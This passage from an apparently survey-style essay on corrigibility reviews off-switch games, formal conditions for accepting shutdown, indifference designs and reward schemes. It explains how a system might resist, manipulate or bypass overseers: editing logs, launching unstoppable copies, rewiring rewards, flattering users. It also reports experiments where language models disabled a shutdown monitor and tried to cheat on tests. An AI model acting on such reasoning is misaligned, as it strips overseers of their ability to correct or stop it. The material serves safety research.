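|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 of trials | 1/5 of trials |
| Grit, with the person's policy held fixed | 2/3 | Always |
| Grit, with both free to adapt | 8/9 | 1/5 |
| No grit, but watching costs only 0.1 | 2/3 | 1/10 |

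The grit directly affects only the mouse, but once both sides have adapted, only the person's policy has changed. If watching becomes easier for the person instead, only the mouse's policy changes. An experimenter who spread the grit, waited and then looked only at the mouse would wrongly conclude that its policy does not depend on the ice.

The discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues avoids this mistake by holding the person's policy fixed while it changes the ice. It would also find an arrow from each policy to the other, forming a loop that may have one solution, several or none, just as a game may have several equilibria. Holding the overseer fixed is therefore the right way to find out whether a system adapts, but a poor way to predict how often the overseer will intervene.

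Carey and Everitt model the human's request for shutdown as an ordinary variable, not a decision. This lets them consider any human policy, rational or not, and concentrate on the system's choices. This approach works well if the overseer's habits change more slowly than the system's policy.

### People's reactions in a recommender's training

People can shape a system's policy without making any decision about it, as users did with the recommender scored on predicted clicks. The recommender's influence diagram doesn't show that its policy depends on users, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how this dependence arises.

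Suppose a recommender showed moderate articles to some users with moderate opinions and extreme articles to others. The first group clicked on 30% of later articles. In the second group, 40% adopted extreme views and then clicked on 80% of later articles, while the rest clicked on 20%. A predictor fitted to these records predicts a click rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 after extreme articles, so the recommender shows those. If people became harder to sway and only 10% adopted extreme views, the retrained predictor would predict 0.26, and the recommender would switch to moderate articles. Without retraining, it would keep showing extreme ones.

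The same could happen with an overseer's approval. Developers often train AI systems against a model of human judgement fitted to people's past ratings, and *The Veto Variable* infers from this that people are inside the optimisation process. If the raters were easy to persuade, the fitted model may reward persuasion, and the system's policy will then depend on how persuadable they were, even before anyone has overridden it. Users can also learn how a recommender works and avoid clicking on things they don't want to see again. Their reactions are then also a policy, and the two policies form a loop like the one between the mouse and the person.

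### One agent or two

In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the person and the robot each make two decisions. The person knows their own preferences, while the robot sees only what the person does. All four decisions affect a single utility that they share. The discovery algorithm produces the correct mechanised graph, but the labelling step assigns all four decisions to one agent, because terminal arrows connect them all to the same utility.

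Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and suggest a repair based on memory. An agent that remembers what it has seen and done can work out its last decision first and then its earlier ones, so its decision rules do not depend on each other in a loop. In the assistance game the rules do form a loop, because the best way for the person to reveal a preference depends on how the robot will interpret their behaviour, and the best interpretation depends on how the person behaves. A loop within a supposed single agent could therefore be a sign that there are two. But the repair might also count a forgetful person who leaves notes for themselves as two agents, since the best way to write the notes depends on how they will read them, and vice versa.

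The single label is partly accurate for aligned parties. If their shared utility changes, both policies change to suit it, and neither party's success would frustrate the other's goals. A person who stops the robot is correcting a mistake on behalf of both.

The label also reflects the decision to give the person and the robot a single utility variable. A physical robot has its own reward signal or learned objective, which an engineer could change without changing what the person values. If the model had separate variables for the robot's objective and the person's values, changing the robot's objective would change its policy even with the person's policy held fixed, and the labelling step would find two agents. In the ideal assistance game, the two cannot differ because the game defines them as identical.

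Even when a person and an AI assistant have identical goals, it matters which of them makes the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has obtained code to delete files on a person's computer. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The code is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the assistant knows which. Both receive the same payoff if the code runs, and 0 if it does not.

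| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. That gives an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of policies, the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, while the person answers as before. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4.

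This assistant wants exactly what the person wants, and the person reasons perfectly, yet the assistant bypasses them half the time. It is resisting interference by the definition used so far, because it has adopted a policy that lets the person stop it less often. It does so for the person's benefit, so resistance alone doesn't prove that their goals conflict. Treating the two as one agent would hide the fact that the person has lost a veto.

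Garber and colleagues prove that if one party's observations add nothing to what the other already knows, the better-informed party can make the decision alone without loss. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could therefore decide alone, and the average payoff would rise to 2. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can counterintuitively lead the best assistant to ask less often.

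### When an override carries information

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which the person has all the relevant knowledge. A robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for the person, but does not know how much the action is worth to them. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the robot off.

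Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. This is 2.0 more than acting immediately, which is the expected loss that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by deferring to a perfect judge, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

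They also show that this advantage disappears if the model treats the person as a chance event that allows the action with a fixed probability p. Deferring is then worth 0.4p, which is never more than acting is worth. Lightning that might disable the robot is such an event, since it strikes whether or not the action is good.

A causal diagram can show the person as an ordinary variable without treating them as a natural event like lightning. An automatic cut-out that always detected bad actions would be as useful to the robot as a perfect judge, even though it would not count as an agent. The robot's incentive to defer depends on whether overrides mainly block bad actions. The person's agency matters when circumstances change. If the person's needs change, a competent person will start blocking different actions, while the cut-out will keep blocking the old ones.

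Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any rate of human error, and for different rates on good and bad actions. Let s be the probability that the person blocks a bad action, and f the probability that they block a good one. In the example, the gain from deferring instead of acting is

2.0s − 2.4f.

| The person | Blocks bad actions (s) | Blocks good actions (f) | Gain from deferring |
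|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges correctly | 100% | 0% | 2.0 |
| Is wrong one time in four | 75% | 25% | 0.9 |
| Is wrong half the time | 50% | 50% | −0.2 |
| Catches every bad action but is overcautious | 100% | 80% | 0.08 |
| Blocks at random, 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | −0.16 |

If the person misjudges good and bad actions at the same rate e, deferring is worth 2.4 − 4.4e. This falls to 0.4, the value of acting, when e is about 45%. If the person never allows a bad action, deferring is better than acting until they block five in six good actions.

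Wängberg and colleagues model a person who errs as a player whose utility is the reverse of the true one. The robot aims to benefit the person, but the two are sometimes opponents because they disagree about what would do so.

A robot that is more confident that the action is good tolerates fewer human errors:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring does not pay |
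|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Such confidence is dangerous when mistaken. Suppose the probability that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.99. The robot will bypass a person who errs 5% of the time, although deferring would be worth 2.18 and acting only 0.4. Carey and Everitt note that such inaccurate prior beliefs can stop assistance-game agents from following the instructions that would correct them.

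In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the available evidence, so designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Excess uncertainty reduced value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also warn that their result assumes the robot can learn about the action's worth only from the person's decision. If a test could reveal that worth but reduced the value by 0.1, the robot could disable its switch, run the test and obtain 2.3, which is more than it would get by deferring to a person who errs even 3% of the time.

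In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a robot that learns a person's preferences from their choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They assumed that the person chooses almost at random between options of nearly equal value, and found that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

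### A system that gives overrides no corrective value

*The Veto Variable* reaches the opposite conclusion for a system that treats its objective as settled. By the paper's definition, such a system expects overrides neither to tell it anything useful about its objective nor to correct mistakes it would otherwise make. A greater chance of override therefore lowers the system's expected success for almost any objective.

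The claim applies only to goals that take time and require the system to keep running with the same objective. The goal must not be human welfare itself, and overrides must set it back on average. The comparison also holds fixed people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the harm a typical override does to the goal. The paper acknowledges that these conditions make the claim nearly true by definition.

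In the example, two robots face the same person, a perfect judge who blocks the 40% of actions that are bad. The settled robot treats these blocks as random, so it expects to lose 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from them. The other robot recognises what the judge knows and expects to gain 2.0.

Which of the two results holds therefore depends on whether the system expects overrides to prevent more loss than they cause, as measured by its own objective. In the formula, the off-switch argument requires 2.0s to exceed 2.4f, while a settled system assumes that s and f are equal. Uncertainty about the objective is one reason to expect overrides to help. Another is that a robot that knows its objective exactly may still make mistakes that a person would catch. The mouse had no such reason to expect help from the arm, which moved it left wherever the cheese was.

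An expected loss of 0.16 is not by itself a reason for the settled robot to resist. *The Veto Variable* compares accepting the loss with becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers and removing them. Suppose trying to influence the overseers loses the robot 0.02 and has an even chance of recovering 0.10 of the 0.16. With probability 0.2, the overseer notices and blocks the action for certain, which leaves the robot 0.24 worse off than before. The attempt is worth 0.05 − 0.02 − 0.048 = −0.018, so the robot should comply. If the chance of detection were only 0.05, the attempt would be worth +0.018. The paper does not predict which response a real system would choose, because nobody knows the relevant losses and probabilities. If the robot removed people altogether, it would also lose the power, hardware and maintenance they supply.

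A goal of human welfare rules out removing humanity, but the paper argues that it may not protect the few people who can override the system. The paper assumes that the goal adds up everyone's welfare, that manipulating overseers harms only those overseers, and that the most the system could achieve equals the population's total welfare. The goal then counts the harm only in proportion to the overseers' share of the population, which the paper puts at roughly 20,000 people in 8.1 billion. This would deter only manipulation that gained the system less than about 2.5 millionths of the most it could achieve. The result fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, if it counts a loss of control as a harm to everyone, or if the system expects enough benefit from being corrected.

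Overseers may also intervene less because a system has earned their trust, which is not a loss of control. The paper distinguishes earned trust from loss of control with a causal diagram in which the system's policy determines its conduct, the overseer observes that conduct, and the observation informs the decision to override. A system might instead influence the observation directly, for example by editing its activity log. One test for such manipulation is whether the system would do worse if the log had to be accurate. If it would not, it can influence the overseer only through its conduct.

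Whether an override counts as an outside event also affected the results of an experiment in which eight AI models were given the premises of the paper's argument and asked what followed. In the first trial, all eight concluded that possible overrides reduce expected success, but only five added that the system has a reason to make them less likely. The other three pointed to a premise that placed the override outside the system's control. The revised premises separated people's ability to intervene, which the system cannot change, from their inclination to do so, which it might. In 60 of 79 answers to the revised version, the models concluded that the system has a reason to make overrides less likely. The experiment shows that current models can follow the argument, but not that any of them acts on it.

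*The Veto Variable* conjectures that AI systems normally have settled objectives, since current training methods do not give them explicit uncertainty about their objectives. It concedes that the evidence is mixed, and that training on human feedback consists largely of people catching a system's errors. A system may not need explicit uncertainty to defer to an overseer. A robot that learned by trial and error could come to defer because deferring earned it an average reward of 2.4, while acting earned 0.4. That would require its reward to track what the overseer cares about. If the reward measured something unrelated, the overseer would be as likely to override high-reward actions as low-reward ones, and the robot would learn to avoid being overridden.

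An experimenter could test which assumption fits a particular system by changing which actions the overseer blocks, but not how often. The overseer would first block the 40% of actions that are bad by the system's own objective, then a random 40%, with time for the system to learn each rule. If the system can bypass the overseer without penalty and treats overrides as useful corrections, it will defer under the first rule and bypass the overseer under the second. A system that doesn't treat overrides as useful corrections will bypass the overseer under both.

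## Formal conditions for accepting shutdown

In the off-switch game, a robot defers to a person when it expects the person's decision to be better than its own, so the person's control depends on the robot's estimate. Carey and Everitt ask what a system has to do, whatever its reasons, for a person to be able to stop it and to be no worse off on average for having used it.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. They wanted systems that tolerate or assist correction, do not manipulate their programmers, repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons, and preserve people's ability to correct them and any systems they create. Carey and Everitt restate much of this as conditions on a causal model.

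### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt model shutdown as a sequence of five variables. The system makes an early decision (D₁), the person makes a request (H, where 0 means "stop"), and the system then decides whether to obey (D₂). The last two variables are the shutdown event (S, where 0 means that the shutdown is complete) and the person's utility (U, where 0 is neutral).

The system may be pursuing an objective quite different from the person's utility, U. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the person is equally likely to benefit from a conversation (L = 1) or be harmed by it (L = 0). If the chatbot does not manipulate them, they ask it to continue when they benefit and to stop when they don't. Manipulation reverses these requests. The person's utility is U = S(2L − 1), which is +1 if the chatbot continues (S = 1) and the conversation benefits them, −1 if it continues and the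 conversation harms them, and 0 if it stops (S = 0).

Carey and Everitt contrast two chatbot policies. The "respect-obey" chatbot does not manipulate the person and does what they ask, while the "manipulate-invert" chatbot manipulates them and then does the opposite of what they ask. The manipulation reverses the person's request and the chatbot reverses it again, so both chatbots continue exactly when the person benefits, and both give an average utility of ½.

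### Obedience

Carey and Everitt call a system obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

If someone sets the request to "stop", the system is certain to shut down. Setting the request is an object-level intervention, and it applies whatever the person would otherwise have asked for.

A weaker condition requires only that the system stop whenever people actually ask it to. A chatbot programmed to ignore requests to stop meets this condition if all its users enjoy it and never ask. So does one that charms its users until none of them thinks of leaving. The intervention exposes both by supplying the missing request. A record of complying with every request is therefore evidence only for the weaker condition. To test the stronger one, an overseer has to ask the system to stop in situations where they normally wouldn't.

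Since shutdown includes any subagents, a system that tries to stop but has left one running is disobedient.

### Vigilance and caution

Obeying a person's requests doesn't help them if they ask for the wrong thing. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue would leave them worse off than stopping it. A vigilant person may also request shutdown when it isn't needed. Although vigilance describes the person, Carey and Everitt require the system to behave so that the person is certain to be vigilant. A system can violate this requirement by threatening or deceiving the person, or by withholding information. The more the person knows about what the system will do next, the less often they need to stop it to be safe.

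These conditions still allow a system to make itself indispensable. Suppose a hospital lets a program take over its prescriptions. The hospital's utility is now −4 if the program stays on and −10 if it is switched off. A vigilant manager leaves it on, and the program would stop if asked, yet the hospital would have been better off without it. Carey and Everitt therefore also require caution, which means that the person's expected utility if the system shut down, E[U_{S=0}], is at least 0.

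They call a system with all three properties shutdown instructable and prove that the person's expected utility from it is never negative. The proof first considers situations where continuing would be worse for the person than shutdown. A vigilant person then asks the system to stop, and an obedient system stops, so the person gets the value of shutdown. In all other situations, continuing is by definition at least as good as shutdown. The average over all situations is therefore at least the average value of shutdown, which is 0 or more because the system is cautious.

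The chatbot's equations also cover policies that Carey and Everitt do not discuss. Every chatbot in this table is cautious, because stopping always has a utility of 0.

| Policy | If the person benefits | If the person is worse off | Average utility | Obedient? | Person vigilant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects and obeys | Continues (+1) | Stops (0) | ½ | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates and inverts | Continues (+1) | Stops (0) | ½ | No | Yes |
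| Manipulates and obeys | Stops (0) | Continues (−1) | −½ | Yes | No |
| Respects but never stops | Continues (+1) | Continues (−1) | 0 | No | Yes |

The obedient manipulator does the most harm of the four, because it carries out requests it has corrupted. The manipulate-invert chatbot fails only on obedience. Oddly, its users count as vigilant, because it never keeps running when that would hurt them, so they never fail to request a shutdown they need.

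The three conditions allow some kinds of manipulation. Carey and Everitt imagine a system that cures cancer and meanwhile manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, since they gain overall. The conditions also do not cover what the system intends, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted systems that do not attempt to manipulate. But researchers can test the conditions without looking inside the system or assuming that it maximises anything. Each result holds only for a particular person and a particular way of interacting with them.

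### Stopping when it should, without being told

Supervising a system constantly may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt also define shutdown alignment. A system is shutdown aligned if it stops whenever the person would be better off with it stopped, whether or not they ask. Every shutdown instructable system is shutdown aligned, and shutdown alignment combined with caution again guarantees non-negative expected utility. Shutdown alignment doesn't require obedience. For example, the manipulate-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned because it works out what the person needs, even though it ignores what they say.

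Carey and Everitt prove that alignment does imply the weaker form of obedience, along with vigilance, under four conditions. The system must not shut down in every case, its own decision must determine whether it shuts down, it must be cautious, and it must be uncertain about what the person wants. This uncertainty means that when the person asks it to stop, or fails to be vigilant, it must think it possible that stopping is better. The result does not apply to the manipulate-invert chatbot, which has reversed the person's request and is therefore certain that "stop" means they are enjoying the conversation.

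The system can be certain only because it knows exactly how its manipulation works and what the person cares about. Non-obstruction, an idea from the AI researcher Alexander Turner, tests what happens if the person changes their mind. Carey and Everitt formalise it by changing the rules that produce the person's utility and requests while keeping the system's policy fixed. The policy is non-obstructive if, after every such change under consideration, the person is at least as well off as they would be if the system shut down.

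Suppose the person no longer cares about the conversation and only wants the chatbot to obey, with a utility of +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Their requests follow the same rule as before. The manipulate-invert chatbot disobeys every time, for a utility of −1. A chatbot that always stopped would obey half the time, for an average of 0. The manipulate-invert chatbot therefore obstructs the person, although it served their original interests perfectly.

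Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that does not itself undermine vigilance. To show that disobedience always obstructs, they take any situation in which the system might continue despite a request, and give the person a utility that falls steeply when this happens. However small the chance of disobedience, a large enough loss makes shutdown the better option, which is why the definition of obedience requires certainty. The theorem is also very strict because it covers people with any values, including those who would suffer enormously from one ignored request. It does not require caution, so an indispensable system can be non-obstructive.

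A system in an assistance game can fail in the same way as the manipulate-invert chatbot. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, a person has one of three preferences and reports it. Manipulation might shift each report to the next option or leave it unchanged, and the system has to guess which. The system judges it optimal to manipulate the person and decode the report according to its guess. The person's expected utility is more than ⅔ if the guess is right and −⅔ if it is wrong. Following the report without manipulating the person gives ⅔ in both cases.

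### Removing the incentive to influence the request

Two earlier proposals try to make a system accept shutdown by adjusting its objective. Utility indifference, which goes back to work by Stuart Armstrong in 2010, uses the compensating reward described earlier. Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, has the system choose the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

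R_N is the reward for the normal task, and R_S is a penalty of −k if the system has not shut down. The system plans for both requests but treats each as imposed from outside, so it has no control incentive on the request, as with utility indifference.

Carey and Everitt analyse both designs in general terms, and some invented numbers show how they differ. Suppose a chatbot earns nothing more once someone asks it to stop, k is 20, and the chatbot can begin in one of four ways:

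| Early decision | Chance of a request to stop | Reward if no request comes | Score under the ordinary objective | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat normally | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Talk the person out of leaving | 10% | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| Launch a second chatbot that nobody can stop | 50% | 11 | 11 | 11 | −9 |
| Flatter the person, who enjoys it and forgets to leave | 10% | 12 | 10.8 | 12 | 12 |

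Under the ordinary objective, talking the person out of leaving scores higher than chatting normally, because it keeps the conversation going. Under both kinds of indifference, chatting normally scores higher, because the chance of a shutdown request no longer affects the score.

Utility indifference still favours launching the second chatbot over chatting normally. The compensating reward brings the total after a request back up to 11, which cancels any penalty for failing to shut down, so the system plans as if no request will ever come. It also has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during shutdown. Causal indifference corrects this by evaluating what would happen if the request did come. The second chatbot would keep running, so the system would incur a penalty of 20, which outweighs the extra unit of reward.

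Neither design prevents the flattery. The chatbot flatters because flattery earns reward, and the person's failure to leave is a side effect. Removing the incentive to influence a request doesn't stop a system from influencing it for other reasons. Carey and Everitt give a formal example in which both designs manipulate a person, who then sometimes fails to request shutdown. The person's average utility is −¼, so shutting the system down from the start would have been better for them.

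The guarantees for utility indifference and causal indifference both assume that an indifferent system will leave the person vigilant. Given this and some further conditions, utility indifference yields only the weaker form of obedience, because it covers only requests that might actually occur. Causal indifference yields full obedience if an obedient policy exists, the system is cautious and the penalty is large enough.

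Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints. It works by construction, but two of the constraints refer to the person's true utility. A designer who could specify that utility could build a system to maximise it, and one of the main reasons to want a corrigible system is that designers may get the utility wrong. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, or penalties for actions with large or irreversible effects. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for a system that runs an electricity network or has passed its work to others.

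### An agent that obeys

Causal indifference also shows that a system can be an agent in the causal sense and still accept shutdown. For example, suppose the mouse on the ice can now stay in the middle square, and on some trials a light comes on as a signal to stay there. The mouse gains 1 for finding the cheese and loses 2 for moving while the light is on.

The mouse stays put when the light is on, because moving is then worth at most 1 − 2 = −1. When the light is off, it goes right, as before, but learns to go left if an experimenter tilts the floor or moves the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds a terminal arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy and labels the mouse's choice a decision. The mouse is also obedient, because it is certain to stay if the experimenter switches on the light.

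The two definitions are compatible because they involve different interventions. Agency concerns how the policy changes when the rules change, and obedience concerns what a settled policy does when one variable, the request, takes a particular value. But an optimal agent adapts to the rules, so it obeys only as long as they make obeying worthwhile. If the experimenter turned the penalty into a bonus, the mouse would learn to move when the light came on. A designer could instead build in the response to the light so that no training could alter it. The mouse would still pass the test for agency, because its choice when the light is off would still adapt. But the correctness theorem for that test assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change, and the mouse would no longer do so.

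A system that accepts shutdown can also stop doing so when its surroundings change, even if its rewards stay the same. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, studied systems that eventually enter a shutdown state they cannot leave. Suppose that in one setting every policy within some margin of the best reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within half that margin does so in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but that it can leave. An arbitrarily small change of setting can create such a state. They point out that requiring eventual shutdown is weaker than requiring obedience, because the system may first resist for a while or influence the decision to stop it.

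### Why one reward may not be enough

The mouse obeys because its penalty of 2 exceeds anything it could gain from the cheese. The penalty must be larger when a system has more to gain or when its chance of disobeying is smaller. If a policy gains a system 10 units and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disobedience, only a penalty above 10,000 will deter the system from using it. If the chance is one in a million, the penalty must exceed 10 million. Carey and Everitt can use a finite penalty because their models contain a finite number of deterministic policies, so a nonzero chance of disobedience can't be arbitrarily small.

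According to *The Law of Stop*, Benavoli and colleagues proved that an ordinary utility scale cannot express the rule that a system must never disobey a stop command, because the penalty for disobeying would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer has to give the command lexical priority instead, so that the system considers its task only when choosing among options that obey the command.

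In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a related impossibility for a version of the list by Soares and colleagues. This version requires a system to shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause a press of its shutdown button, create only corrigible successors and otherwise pursue its task. No single reward function can make a reward-maximising system meet all these requirements across a certain class of environments, where shutting down earns 0 for ever, some catastrophic states earn a positive reward by mistake, and the system can rewire its rewards to a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one.

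Suppose genuine rewards are at most 1 per step, rewired rewards are 2.5, and the system weights each step's reward at 0.9 times the previous step's. A lifetime of the best genuine rewards is worth 10, rewiring is worth 22.5, and shutting down is worth 0, so the system rewires itself and stays on. The proof assumes that the system maximises whatever reward it will actually receive. A system that evaluated the future with its current reward function, like two of the designs in the grid of rocks and diamonds, would have no incentive to rewire itself, but it would still prefer the mis-scored catastrophe to being off.

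Nayebi's remedy is to replace the single reward with five. In descending order of weight, they reward the system for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights must be far enough apart that gains on the lower rewards cannot outweigh a loss on the top one. For example, with weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1 and a task reward between −1 and 1, acting without approval changes the top score from +1 to −1, a weighted loss of 20. Acting gains nothing on the off switch, because waiting already keeps it working. The system could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding large or irreversible effects and 2 from the task, a total of 19, so it waits.

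Nayebi's assistant always asks, which was not the best policy in the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues. But it can also send messages, and in that example the benefit of telling the person which code it had would be greater than the loss from always asking.

Waiting for approval does not guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi proves that corrigible policies can harm people on average, and that beneficial policies can be incorrigible. To show that this design is beneficial, Nayebi relies on Carey and Everitt's theorem and assumes that the person is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm. Carey and Everitt make the system responsible for the person's vigilance. Rewarding truthfulness partly achieves this, but a system that sends no messages also earns the full reward for truthfulness, so a system with a mistaken task reward could leave the person uninformed.

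The guarantee degrades gradually if the system learns its five rewards imperfectly. In the one-step case, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. No such bound covers a system that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary system will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program will ever stop. Whether a system will violate corrigibility within a fixed number of steps is decidable, and a randomised procedure can answer this efficiently.

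### Rewarding a system as if it had refused

A single reward may be enough if the system does not add up its rewards over time. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from a version of the robot's grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Crossing one tile may trigger a request to shut down, and pressing a button disables such requests. With its original goal, the robot goes straight to its target and refuses any request. If its designers forbid refusal, it presses the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it loops back over the tile to trigger more requests.

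Hudson's solution has two steps. The designers first let the robot refuse requests for free, which makes pressing the button a waste of time. They then change the reward. For each action, the robot immediately receives the total reward it could expect under the original goal if it refused all requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With invented values and a bonus of 0.1, the options compare as follows:

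| Route | Response to requests | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Straight to the target | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| By way of the button | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
| By way of the button | Accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now goes straight to the target and stops if asked. It receives the whole prediction as its reward when it selects an action, so it ignores later rewards and considers the future only through that prediction. Nayebi's impossibility result therefore does not apply to it, since that result concerns systems that maximise a discounted sum of rewards. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not value its own preservation, with no loss of performance until someone requests an update.

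Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive every update sent through the designated channels. In a mechanised causal model, this means the policy does not depend on the rule people use to update the system. Hudson also defines a stricter property, interruptibility, which requires that the possibility of an override partway through an action also not affect which action the system chooses. The mouse that turned left because the mechanical arm kept moving it would fail this condition, even though it complied with the person. An interruptible system does not adapt to overrides, but it can still be an agent because its policy responds to everything else that affects its original goal.

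The method gives the system no reason to preserve vigilance. The flattering chatbot would still flatter, because flattery has the highest value even if the chatbot refuses every request. Hudson accepts that the transformation covers only obedience and leaves vigilance and caution to the original goal. The method also requires that every way of blocking updates leave the system at least slightly worse off, since otherwise nothing discourages the system from using it. To make a system build only corrigible successors, the designers need to know which actions would create incorrigible ones.

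Hudson tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor and their goal was to pass, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, but still tried to cheat in 92% of cases. Because the prompt gave the models their goal, the test shows that they can follow such a goal, but not that training would instil it.

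According to *The Veto Variable*, designing a system that is stably indifferent to correction is still an unsolved problem. The paper also calls such a design the strongest available reply to its own argument that overrides are a disadvantage to goal-directed systems.

### A narrower problem

Some of this work may address a harder problem than safety requires. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks only that systems shut down on request, and do not prevent requests, when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. They should otherwise pursue their goals competently. A system could ignore a request to abandon a crossword, or encourage people to shut it down, and still meet this standard.

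Thorstad argues that existing theorems do not show this narrower problem to be difficult. The main example is one of the shutdown-button theorems mentioned earlier, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. It makes five assumptions familiar from decision theory, and a sixth that the system cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, a system that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably prevent it from being pressed. For example, if carrying on is worth 10 to the system and shutdown is worth 0, cutting the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% raises its expected utility from 5 to 9.

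Thorstad replies that a request changes what the system should believe. Suppose an urgent request raises the chance that carrying on will cause a catastrophe from 0% to 5%, and the system's objective gives the catastrophe a utility of −1,000. Carrying on then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the system prefers to shut down. A system that gives weight to people's wishes may also prefer not to tamper with the button after they have asked it to stop, which contradicts the sixth assumption. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

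The reply works if the system's objective counts the catastrophe as bad, but the request changes nothing if the objective gives the catastrophe no weight. This limitation matters because a large part of the case for corrigibility is that it protects against mistaken objectives. Thorstad answers that those who expect resistance need to argue that systems will be this badly mistaken, and that ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster is a much more serious failure than not doing everything people want.

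The reply also applies mainly to the later decision in Carey and Everitt's model, because Thorstad places the request before the system can tamper with the button. A chatbot that steers the conversation so that no request comes makes its choice earlier, without a warning to learn from. Thorstad's definition rules this out when a catastrophe is at stake, but the argument from updated beliefs gives the system no reason to avoid it.

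Thorstad also objects that some remedies sacrifice performance. Thornley has proposed systems that have no preference between futures of different lengths, and so will not give up anything to extend their own. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents towards this in a grid where pressing a button delays shutdown by three steps, which gives an agent more time to collect coins. Ordinary agents often learn to press the button, while these agents press it about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. The coins they lose are ones they could collect only by delaying their own shutdown, which the method is meant to prevent. The objection is stronger where people would be glad for the system to continue, because a system that is neutral about length does not take their wishes into account. Hudson adds that the method may not even make systems corrigible, since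 such a system treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

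## Simulated learners whose actions are overridden

Designers can also change how a system responds to human interference by changing how it learns, without changing its objective. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts a policy after each step, using a record of what happened. Some algorithms make these adjustments without taking overrides into account. Simulations can show whether a given learner adapts to an override rule and, if so, whether it yields or resists.

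### Interruptible agents

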